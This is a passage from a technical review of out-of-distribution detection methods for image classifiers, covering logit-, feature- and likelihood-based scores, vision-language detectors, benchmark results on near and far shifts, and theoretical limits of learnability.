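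The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input, at a temperature of 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

They use $-E(x)$ as the score, so that higher values mean more familiar. Take one input with logits (6, 1, 0) and another with (3, −2, −3). The second set is the first with 3 subtracted from each logit, and softmax ignores such a shift:

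| Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy score, $-E(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.991 | 6.01 |
| 3, −2, −3 | 0.991 | 3.01 |

The reason is visible in the logarithm of the top probability:

$$\log \max_k \hat p_k = \max_k z_k + E(x)$$

Here the right-hand side is 6 − 6.01 for the first input and 3 − 3.01 for the second, so the overall level of the logits cancels. The energy score keeps that level. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on an image of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

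Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy loss. Familiar images often have higher logits than unfamiliar ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. This weakens the argument by Liu and colleagues that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs and so makes the score reflect how probable an input is.

Energy can also miss a change that softmax would catch. Suppose an alteration gives the cat in a picture some features of a dog, and the logits for cat, dog and truck go from (6, 1, 0) to (6, 5.5, 0). The top probability drops from 0.991 to 0.62, but the energy score rises from 6.01 to 6.48, which indicates that the altered picture is more familiar than the original. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on the observation that unfamiliar images often have flatter logits with a similar average.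 Its score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the others. For the altered cat, it falls from 5.5 to 3.25. But LogitGap is 5.5 for both inputs in the table, so it can't separate the pair that energy separates.

All these scores are computed from the logits alone. The earlier classifier with weights 4 and 0 produces the same logits for the familiar input and the altered one, so each score is the same for both.

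### Scores from the features

Two inputs with equal logits can still have different features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to compare a new input's features, $f(x)$, with those of the training data. One first averages the features of the training examples in each class $k$ to get a class mean, $\mu_k$. One then computes a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around their class means, and which all classes share. The distance to the nearest class is

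$$M(x) = \min_k\, (f(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first feature then adds 0.25 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100. The method can therefore be very sensitive to a detail that hardly varied in training, provided the features still represent it.

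It also assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a standard test for this on the features they used, and the classes failed. The calculation needs labelled training data and the inverse of $\Sigma$, which they note can be numerically unstable.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain why the distance often fails on near inputs. It adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and gave it pictures from CIFAR-10, which shows similar objects. The 120 directions with the most variation separated the two sets of pictures. In the remaining directions the two sets looked alike, and the sum of those contributions swamped the difference. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance, $M_0$:

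$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k\, \bigl(M_k(x) - M_0(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M_k$ is the distance to class $k$, and $M_0$ is the distance computed with a single mean and covariance matrix for all the training data. In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the two terms are nearly equal and cancel. In a simulation where only one dimension separated familiar from unfamiliar data, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, and this adjustment can be combined with the relative distance.

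Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and use nearest neighbours. They scale the features of every training example to length 1 and store them. For a new input they scale its features in the same way, measure the distance to each stored example, and sort these distances. The score is

$$S(x) = -r_k(x)$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest example. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, so a handful of odd training examples can't make an input look familiar. Search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds, even among billions of images.

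Scaling was important because distances between raw features from an ordinary classifier worked poorly. But it also removes the features' overall magnitude. Features of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the score doesn't reflect how strongly the network responded to an input. An input similar to the training data will also stay near its old neighbours if a change barely alters its features, even if that change is important.

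### Combining features and outputs

Logit-based scores ignore whatever the final layer discards, and feature-based scores ignore how the final layer uses the features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two in a method called virtual-logit matching. It takes three steps:

1. Find the principal space, which consists of the main directions in which the training features lie. For a new input, compute the residual $r(x)$, the length of the part of its features outside that space.
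2. Multiply the residual by a constant, $\alpha$, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the top logit on training data.
3. Treat the product as the logit of an extra, unfamiliar class, and apply softmax.

The score is the probability of that extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

An input with logits of 6, 1 and 0 scores 0.007 if $\alpha r(x)$ is 1, and 0.73 if it is 7. The extra class acts as a "none of these" option, which ordinary softmax lacks. Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by $\alpha r(x) + E(x)$, so ViM in effect adds the residual to the energy. ViM needs the training features but no retraining. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also lists the residual as a separate score, but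 the residual alone ignores which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for its weaker results on nature photographs, where fine distinctions between classes matter.

Whether these scores would detect an altered familiar input depends on how the alteration changes the features. To illustrate, we add a third feature, $x_3$, to the earlier classifier with weights 4 and 0. This feature represents a detail such as the bottle. It is always about 1 in training, and its weight is also 0. The class means are (1, 1, 1) for A and (−1, −1, 1) for B. We assume that both classes have the same number of examples and that every feature varies independently around its class mean with a standard deviation of 0.1.

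| Score | Familiar input (1, 1, 1) | Conflicting cues (1, −1, 1) | Missing detail (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Energy score | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | −1 | 200 | −1 |
| Distance to nearest class mean, after scaling | 0 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| Residual, with a two-dimensional principal space | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

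The fifth row stands in for the nearest-neighbour distance, since most training examples lie close to their class mean.

All the feature-based scores detect the conflicting cues, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agreed in training. Only the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances detect the missing detail. Removing it adds 100 to both the distance from class A and the background distance, so the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts one from the other, does not change. The residual misses it because Wang and colleagues measure features from an origin set by the final layer, not from the training mean. A feature that is always near 1 therefore counts as one of the main directions that make up the principal space, and reducing it to 0 keeps the input inside that space.

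So the subtraction that helps detect new classes can hide a change in a detail that was constant in training. The example also assumes that feature collapse hasn't removed the changed detail, which favours feature-based scores.

### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure changes what the network learns. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training detectors on an auxiliary set of outliers as well as the familiar data, in the hope that they would also detect outliers of other kinds. For a classifier, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, write the objective as

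$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_{\text{in}}) + \alpha\, \text{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, \hat p(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on familiar inputs. In the second term, $U$ gives each class a probability of $1/K$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction for an outlier is from $U$. The weight of this term is $\alpha$. With three classes, training pushes the probabilities for an outlier towards one third each. After training, any of the scores above can serve as the detector.

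Liu and colleagues instead train with a loss that penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this directly widens the energy gap between the two groups, whereas ordinary outlier exposure only trains the classifier to give outliers uniform probabilities. For classifiers of CIFAR images, Liu and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR.

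A uniform target can discard useful similarities between an outlier and the known classes. In Wan and colleagues' example, the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the target gives all three classes the same probability. Their method, AOE, softens the network's own prediction with a temperature and uses the result as the target. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 0, 0 and 2, the prediction is (0.11, 0.11, 0.79). A temperature of 4 turns it into (0.27, 0.27, 0.45), which is much less confident but still highest for truck. The method learns the temperature during training.

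The choice of outliers limits what the network can learn from them. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) concludes that the method falls short when the familiar data are highly diverse or the anomalies very subtle. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, random natural images were not very informative as outliers. A robot would probably learn equally little from them about a table without its bottle. A uniform target can also be wrong for an altered familiar input. If the alteration turns class A into class B, the network should learn to predict B, which requires altered examples with correct labels.

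When suitable outliers are hard to collect, researchers synthesise them. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier methods. Dream-OOD generates fake images, while VOS and NPOS construct fake features from familiar ones near the boundaries of their classes. Features take less computation to produce than images.

Ye and colleagues take their own outliers from the backgrounds of training images. Their network computes features $f_j$ at each position $j$ in a grid over the image. A position counts as background if its features alone would give the image's true class a very low probability. Further training then adds a penalty that shrinks the features at the background positions, $B$:

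$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} \max\bigl(\lVert f_j \rVert - m,\; 0\bigr)$$

where $m$ is a length below which there is no penalty. The branches behind a bird then contribute less to the answer. This should help when the object has gone but its usual background remains, as with the green hillside that a classifier labelled as sheep. It could do harm when the detail that matters lies in the background, because the penalty shrinks that detail's features too.

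### Likelihood and likelihood ratios

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and many such models can compute a likelihood, the probability density $p(x)$ they assign to an input. A detector can flag inputs with a low likelihood as possibly unfamiliar. This method doesn't need class labels, but it usually requires a second model alongside the classifier.

In their work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues observed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags inputs with low likelihood would then accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images.

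A point can have high density under a distribution and still be unlike typical samples from it. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If we draw that many numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, the resulting point almost always lies about 55 units from the origin. The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times that at a typical point, but practically no sample falls near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Unfamiliar images could similarly lie in a high-density region that familiar images almost never occupy.

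Another difficulty is that the background can contribute much of an image's likelihood. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier remedy that compares two generative models, one of the foreground and one of the background. In a simplified form, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

where $p$ comes from a model of the familiar images and $p_0$ from a model that captures mainly their backgrounds. If foreground and background are independent and the two models agree on the background, its contributions cancel. What remains is how much better $p$ accounts for the foreground. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features, with Gaussian distributions in place of the two generative models.

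An altered familiar input should have a low likelihood if the model has learned which details go together. For example, a model that has learned that the bottle always stands on the table would give the empty table a low likelihood. But a model that has mainly learned how neighbouring pixels relate might give the empty table a higher likelihood than the table with the bottle, since bare wood is easier to predict than a printed label. A likelihood ratio wouldn't help if the background model treated the empty table as background.

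### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to give an image and its description similar features. A detector can then compare an image with the names of the known classes, without any training images of those classes. *In or Out?* (2023) describes one such method, maximum concept matching (MCM). It computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each class name, which depends only on the angle between their feature vectors, and takes the highest softmax probability:

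$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose that the known classes are cat and dog, and that a picture of an airplane has similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 to the two names. With $\tau = 0.01$ its score is 0.88. MCM inherits the weakness of softmax, because "cat" only has to fit better than "dog".

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also applies LogitGap to such similarities, and proves that LogitGap detects unfamiliar images better than MCM when $\tau$ exceeds $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. *In or Out?* uses MCM without temperature scaling, equivalent to $\tau = 1$, so the proof does not cover that setting.

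Negative labels give the detector something else to choose. They are words for things outside the known classes, usually picked from a large vocabulary because they differ in meaning from the class names. If $n_m$ is the image's similarity to the $m$-th negative label, the score becomes the total share of the known classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_m e^{n_m/\tau}}$$

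If "airplane" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.28 to the airplane picture, the picture's score drops from 0.88 under MCM to 0.003. The label doesn't have to be exact, since "helicopter" might also fit the picture better than "cat".

The vocabulary matters more when inputs are close to the known classes. The word "wolf" could help detect a wolf among pictures of dogs, but a rule that selects only words far from the class names might exclude that word. An altered familiar input may have no single word that distinguishes it. To detect that the bottle is missing, a detector would need a phrase for the empty table and image features that match that phrase better than they match the usual description.

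### Several layers and the nearest counterfactual

Some recent methods use information from earlier layers that is missing from the final features. Lee and colleagues had already computed Mahalanobis distances at several layers and combined them in a weighted sum. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues object in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) that fitting those weights requires examples of the unfamiliar or manipulated inputs to be detected. Their method, MACS, compares how the network processes an input with how it usually processes inputs of the predicted class.

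At each chosen layer, MACS compresses the numbers entering the layer. It then sorts them into clusters learned from training data and roughly estimates the class probabilities at that layer from how often each cluster went with each class. Together, the estimates form a map of how the network reached its answer, and the score reflects how well this map matches the typical one for the predicted class. An altered input might look like class B in an early layer and like class A at the end, which would be unusual for an input classified as A even if the final confidence were high.

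The compression may remove evidence of a change, though. MACS keeps only the directions to which a layer's weights respond most strongly. In the classifier with weights 4 and 0, the final layer responds only to $x_1$, so MACS would drop $x_2$ there. It could still detect a change in $x_2$ if an earlier layer gave $x_2$ some weight.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measure how far an input is from getting a different answer. A counterfactual, in their sense, is a minimally changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to another class. They search for one counterfactual for each class other than the predicted class $\hat y$, working with features because searching over pixels costs more. If $c_y$ is the counterfactual for class $y$ and $\mu$ the mean of all training features, the score is

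$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq \hat y} \frac{\lVert c_y - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) - \mu \rVert}$$

A low score means the input is unfamiliar. The method relies on earlier findings that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to class boundaries than familiar ones. It also gives a person examples of what would have changed the classifier's answer. It is slower than reading off a logit, and the search for these examples takes up most of the running time.

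This should work for a new class that falls between two known ones, but an altered familiar input can be as far from the boundary as the original. The two-feature classifier with weights 4 and 0 has its boundary at $x_1 = 0$. The familiar input (1, 1) and the altered input (1, −1) are both a distance of 1 from that boundary and $\sqrt{2}$ from the training mean, so both score 0.71. Stoica and colleagues used nearest-neighbour searches for counterfactuals in their experiments, which might give the two inputs different distances. An exact search would give them the same distance, because the classifier's boundary doesn't depend on the detail that changed.

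## How well do detectors catch the near cases, and what limits them?

Detectors can now flag most images that plainly differ from the training data, but they still miss many that resemble a known class. Most results below are miss rates, meaning the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Scoring images at random would give a miss rate of 95%.

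### Where the near images come from

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses two test sets of near cases for classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from other classes that are close in meaning to those thousand. NINCO has only 5,879 images from 64 classes, but its makers inspected every image to keep out the thousand known classes.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, point out that NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector might respond to a difference in style rather than content. To avoid this, they searched for unfamiliar images inside ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without any of the thousand labels. Two annotators examined each of these using a language model's description, a reverse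 image search and a list of the known classes it most resembled, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 655 images showed something definite outside the thousand classes and 962 showed a known class. They couldn't settle the other 980. One of the 655, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray", shows a small fish called a Denison barb.

In 358 of the 655, the object is a close relative of the class on its old label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. All of them once passed a human check as members of a known class, which makes Fi-ImageNet-1k an unusually hard test and an unrepresentative sample of the new classes a system might meet.

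Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, instead varied how far the test images were from the training classes within one industrial setting. They dropped foods and other small objects through a prototype sorting machine and photographed each in mid-air against the same blue background. This gave 3.1 million images in 444 classes. In each of four tasks, a classifier learns some of the foods, for example 12 varieties of wheat. Other foods form the near set, and non-food objects such as stones and glass form the far set. Two more sets contain unrelated photographs from public datasets and synthetic images that imitate camera faults.

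The largest task comes closest to testing familiar inputs that have been altered. Its classifier learns 324 undamaged foods, and its near set includes damaged versions of some of them, such as pasta with drilled holes.

### Near and far results for the same detectors

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The table gives percentage miss rates for three of the classifiers and the mean for all eight. ResNet50 learned only from ImageNet's labelled images, while EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B had first trained on much larger collections.

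| Unfamiliar images | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (far) | 31.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Textures (far) | 33.7 | 21.2 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| NINCO (near) | 59.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 27.9 |
| SSB-hard (near) | 73.1 | 33.1 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 80.2 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 69.7 |

Each figure is for the detector that did best on that set with that classifier. Choosing that detector in practice would require labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, so the figures are optimistic. Even so, with EVA02-L, the best detector for each set misses about one in 80 plant images and about two thirds of Fi-ImageNet-1k. The Fi-ImageNet-1k figure is based on only 655 images, so sampling error could shift it by up to four percentage points, far too little to explain the difference.

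AUROC understates the problem. For EVA02-L, the detector with the best AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k (0.842) still accepts most of the images it should flag.

The same pattern appears on the sorting machine. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors and averaged their miss rates over the four tasks, two small networks and three training runs:

| Detector | Other foods (near) | Non-food objects (far) | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic faults |
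|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| Top softmax probability | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |

GRAM, the best detector overall, checks which features are active together at several layers of the network. The energy score misses more of the unrelated photographs than of the non-food objects, so inputs farther from the training data don't reliably produce lower logits in a classifier.

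Good calibration on familiar images did little to help detect unfamiliar ones. The classifiers labeled between 93% and 96% of familiar test images correctly, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.048. But a threshold on their softmax confidence still accepted more than two thirds of the images of other foods as familiar.

With a classifier of almond products, GRAM made some understandable errors, accepting 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which people wouldn't mistake for almonds.

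Krumpl and colleagues argue that a food producer can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product, so they also report results with a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images. At that threshold, GRAM's miss rate rises to 54.6% for other foods and 36.9% for non-food objects.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Some images that a benchmark counts as unfamiliar actually show classes the classifier was trained on. Krumpl and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The classes themselves may overlap, as when the unfamiliar set has a class "hayfield" and the classifier was trained on "hay". Or an image may happen to include a known object, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. The benchmark counts a miss each time a detector correctly accepts one of these images.

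If a fraction $c$ of the supposedly unfamiliar images is really familiar, and the detector accepts a fraction $a$ of those, then a true miss rate of $m$ turns into a measured one of

$$m_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,m + c\,a$$

With $m = 0.10$, $a = 0.95$ and $c = 0.20$, the measured miss rate is 0.27, nearly three times the true one.

The distortion is about that large in practice. For NINCO, researchers had drawn 400 images from each of 11 popular test sets and removed those that contained a known object. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best detector for each. The average miss rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples.

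Label errors also hid much of the difference between near and far cases. SSB has a hard version and an easy one, whose classes are further from ImageNet's. On the full sets, the miss rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% for the easy version and 33.1% for the hard one. On the cleaned samples, they were 7.3% and 24.0%. These samples are small, with 151 and 208 images, but the 17-point gap is several times its sampling error.

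Errors in the familiar set have the opposite effect. The 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, and benchmarks that use the whole set count them as familiar. A detector may reject only 5% of familiar images, and correctly flagging all 655 would use up about a quarter of that limit. It would then need a more lenient threshold and would miss more unfamiliar images.

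ICONIC-444 has much cleaner labels. A separate inspection of 63,936 of its images found 25 with unexpected objects. That check can't catch every error, because people can't tell some of the wheat varieties apart by eye and have to trust the breeders who supplied them.

### What large pretrained models changed

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) made near cases look much easier to detect. The researchers adapted a vision transformer to CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. It detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of over 0.96, up from about 0.85 for the best earlier methods.

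The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues also suggest that pretraining helps. ResNet50, the only one of their eight classifiers without it, had the highest miss rate on every test set. But it was also one of the smaller and least accurate networks, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Krumpl and colleagues add that some test images come from ImageNet-21k, which many modern networks saw during pretraining. For those networks, the images are new only to the final classifier and not to the network beneath it, so the test is a weaker measure of performance on truly new objects.

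The kind of pretraining matters too. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned images, with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The networks were the same size and weren't adapted to ImageNet. DINOv2 used the nearest-neighbour score, and each CLIP-type model used the best of four scores. On four common test sets, DINOv2 missed 29.3% on average, against 54.2% for SigCLIP, a relative of CLIP. On two harder sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O, the averages were 8.9% and 77.2%.

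Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much detail each model's training teaches it to represent. A caption describes an image as a whole, so a model can match it without representing what separates two similar species. DINOv2 has to fill in hidden parts of images, which encourages it to represent detail. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels made DINOv2's results worse on three of the four common sets.

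The 8.9% figure needs confirmation, though. DINOv2 oddly did better on the harder sets than on the common ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a larger version of DINOv2, also with its weights unchanged, using 21 detectors that included nearest neighbours. The best detector missed 29.3% of NINCO and 30.6% of ImageNet-O. Their results still support the ordering, since eight CLIP-type models with maximum concept matching missed an average of 60.9% of NINCO.

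CLIP-type models improve a great deal when they have the right negative labels to choose from. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the same eight models different lists of words for things outside ImageNet's classes. These are the average miss rates in per cent:

| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words far from the class names | 74.6 | 1.2 |
| Close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6 | 40.4 |
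| The correct labels of the test images | 13.8 | – |

The usual rule of picking words far from the class names works very well for plants but excludes most of the words needed for close relatives. With the language model's list, the best of the eight models missed 51.3% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, less than any classifier in the earlier table. So the advantage of image-only pretraining depends on how one scores the captioned models. The last row shows that the image features already contain most of the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar objects, but its method isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing what those objects are.

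That may not hold for specialised images. Krumpl and colleagues report that CLIP and other large models still had high miss rates on ICONIC-444 and no clear advantage over small networks, especially on the near and far sets. A likely reason is that few web captions distinguish one wheat variety from another.

### The diagnosis by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that better detection scores will not solve the problem. They object that low confidence reflects uncertainty about the label rather than about where the input came from. Scores based on features have a similar limit, because an unfamiliar input can have ordinary features.

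In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, and was then shown pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' features. The network had never had to tell cats from dogs.

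To measure how much of this error no detector could remove, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. Real detectors never get unfamiliar examples to train on, so Li and colleagues reason that if even the oracle confuses the two groups, the features must lack the information needed to separate them. They therefore call $1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}}$ the irreducible error. On the harder test sets, the oracle couldn't separate the groups cleanly. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate groups that a linear one can't.

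A second source of error is that irrelevant features can swamp the useful ones, which the relative Mahalanobis distance tries to correct. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one feature and not at all in 99 others. The squared distance along that one feature gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding up all 100 squared distances lowers it to about 0.67.

Li and colleagues measured this loss with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of features varies most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

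A real detector can't choose directions this way, because the useful ones depend on the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that helped most with one set of new classes worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only familiar data, did little or no better than the ordinary distance on the vision transformers.

Logit-based scores also fail because familiar images can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so low confidence in a single label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated images of new classes from familiar images, using only these photographs as the familiar ones, the AUROC was around 0.6.

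They found the same weakness in text. One language model judged whether one sentence follows from another with 96.3% accuracy on its own test data, but it also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset. SNLI uses the same kind of question and the same possible answers, so a user may want the model to accept its examples. The result on QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers, is more telling, and the miss rate there was still above 92%.

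### Ensembles, outliers and scale

The case against ensembles starts from a division of uncertainty into two parts. If $\hat p$ is the prediction of one member and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, then

$$H(\text{average } \hat p) = \text{average } H(\hat p) + \text{disagreement}$$

For the three earlier classifiers that gave class A probabilities of 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.58 comes from disagreement. Many researchers hope that disagreement will reveal unfamiliar inputs, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in a network's final layer, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance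 of a single model.

That argument is weaker when several solutions fit the familiar data. For example, those three classifiers would keep disagreeing about an altered input no matter how much data they were trained on in which the two features agree. The experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it varied only the final layer, on top of one fixed set of features. However, the members of a real ensemble may share a shortcut and so agree.

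Outlier exposure helped on most of the new classes Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered styles or conditions. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including some it should have recognised.

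Adding an explicit class for "anything else" has a similar limit. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

The error falls slowly as models get larger. The largest network tested, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5% on new classes close to ImageNet's. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle at every size, and selecting the right features removed much of the difference. This agrees with the experiment on negative labels, where the models' features were good enough but the detector lacked information about what to detect.

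A perfect model of the familiar data wouldn't remove this difficulty either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A detector with an exact model of the familiar distribution flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector whose model wrongly places the familiar mean far below 0 flags the larger numbers and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the unfamiliar mean were −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be learned from familiar data.

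### What familiar data can teach in principle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) defined this problem mathematically. They consider a family of situations, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar data. Detection is learnable over that family if a single algorithm, trained only on enough labelled familiar examples, performs as close as one likes to the best available detector in every situation.

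An algorithm that has more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in every possible situation. The obstacle is that the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The right decision then depends on how often each source produces that input, but the training data contain nothing about the unfamiliar source.

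Excluding overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. Under some technical assumptions, detection remains unlearnable if the available detectors have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs. It becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of available detectors is rich enough. An algorithm could then accept the inputs it has seen and reject all others, because it would eventually have seen every familiar one. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even at CIFAR size there are $256^{3072}$ of them, so this result has little practical use.

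These theorems concern guarantees across a whole family of situations, so they don't show that a particular detector must fail on a particular kind of input. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some more restricted families.

### Detectors for stated kinds of shift

One possible reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector may not need to recognise everything unfamiliar, as long as it works for the kinds of change its users have named in advance. Li and colleagues themselves cite earlier critics who suggested tailoring detection to specific shifts.

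Some detectors work well on certain kinds of shift. On ICONIC-444, GRAM caught nearly all of the synthetic faults and unrelated photographs, so it could be useful as an alarm for a broken camera. The detector that uses dictionary words caught almost 99% of the plants. Someone who knew that all the unfamiliar inputs would be of these kinds could reasonably rely on those detectors.

Specifying the kind of shift doesn't ensure that a detector will catch every case of it. GRAM caught about 80% of non-food objects on average, but missed nine in ten wood pellets when the familiar foods were almonds. A factory that had tested it only on glass and stones would not have discovered this.

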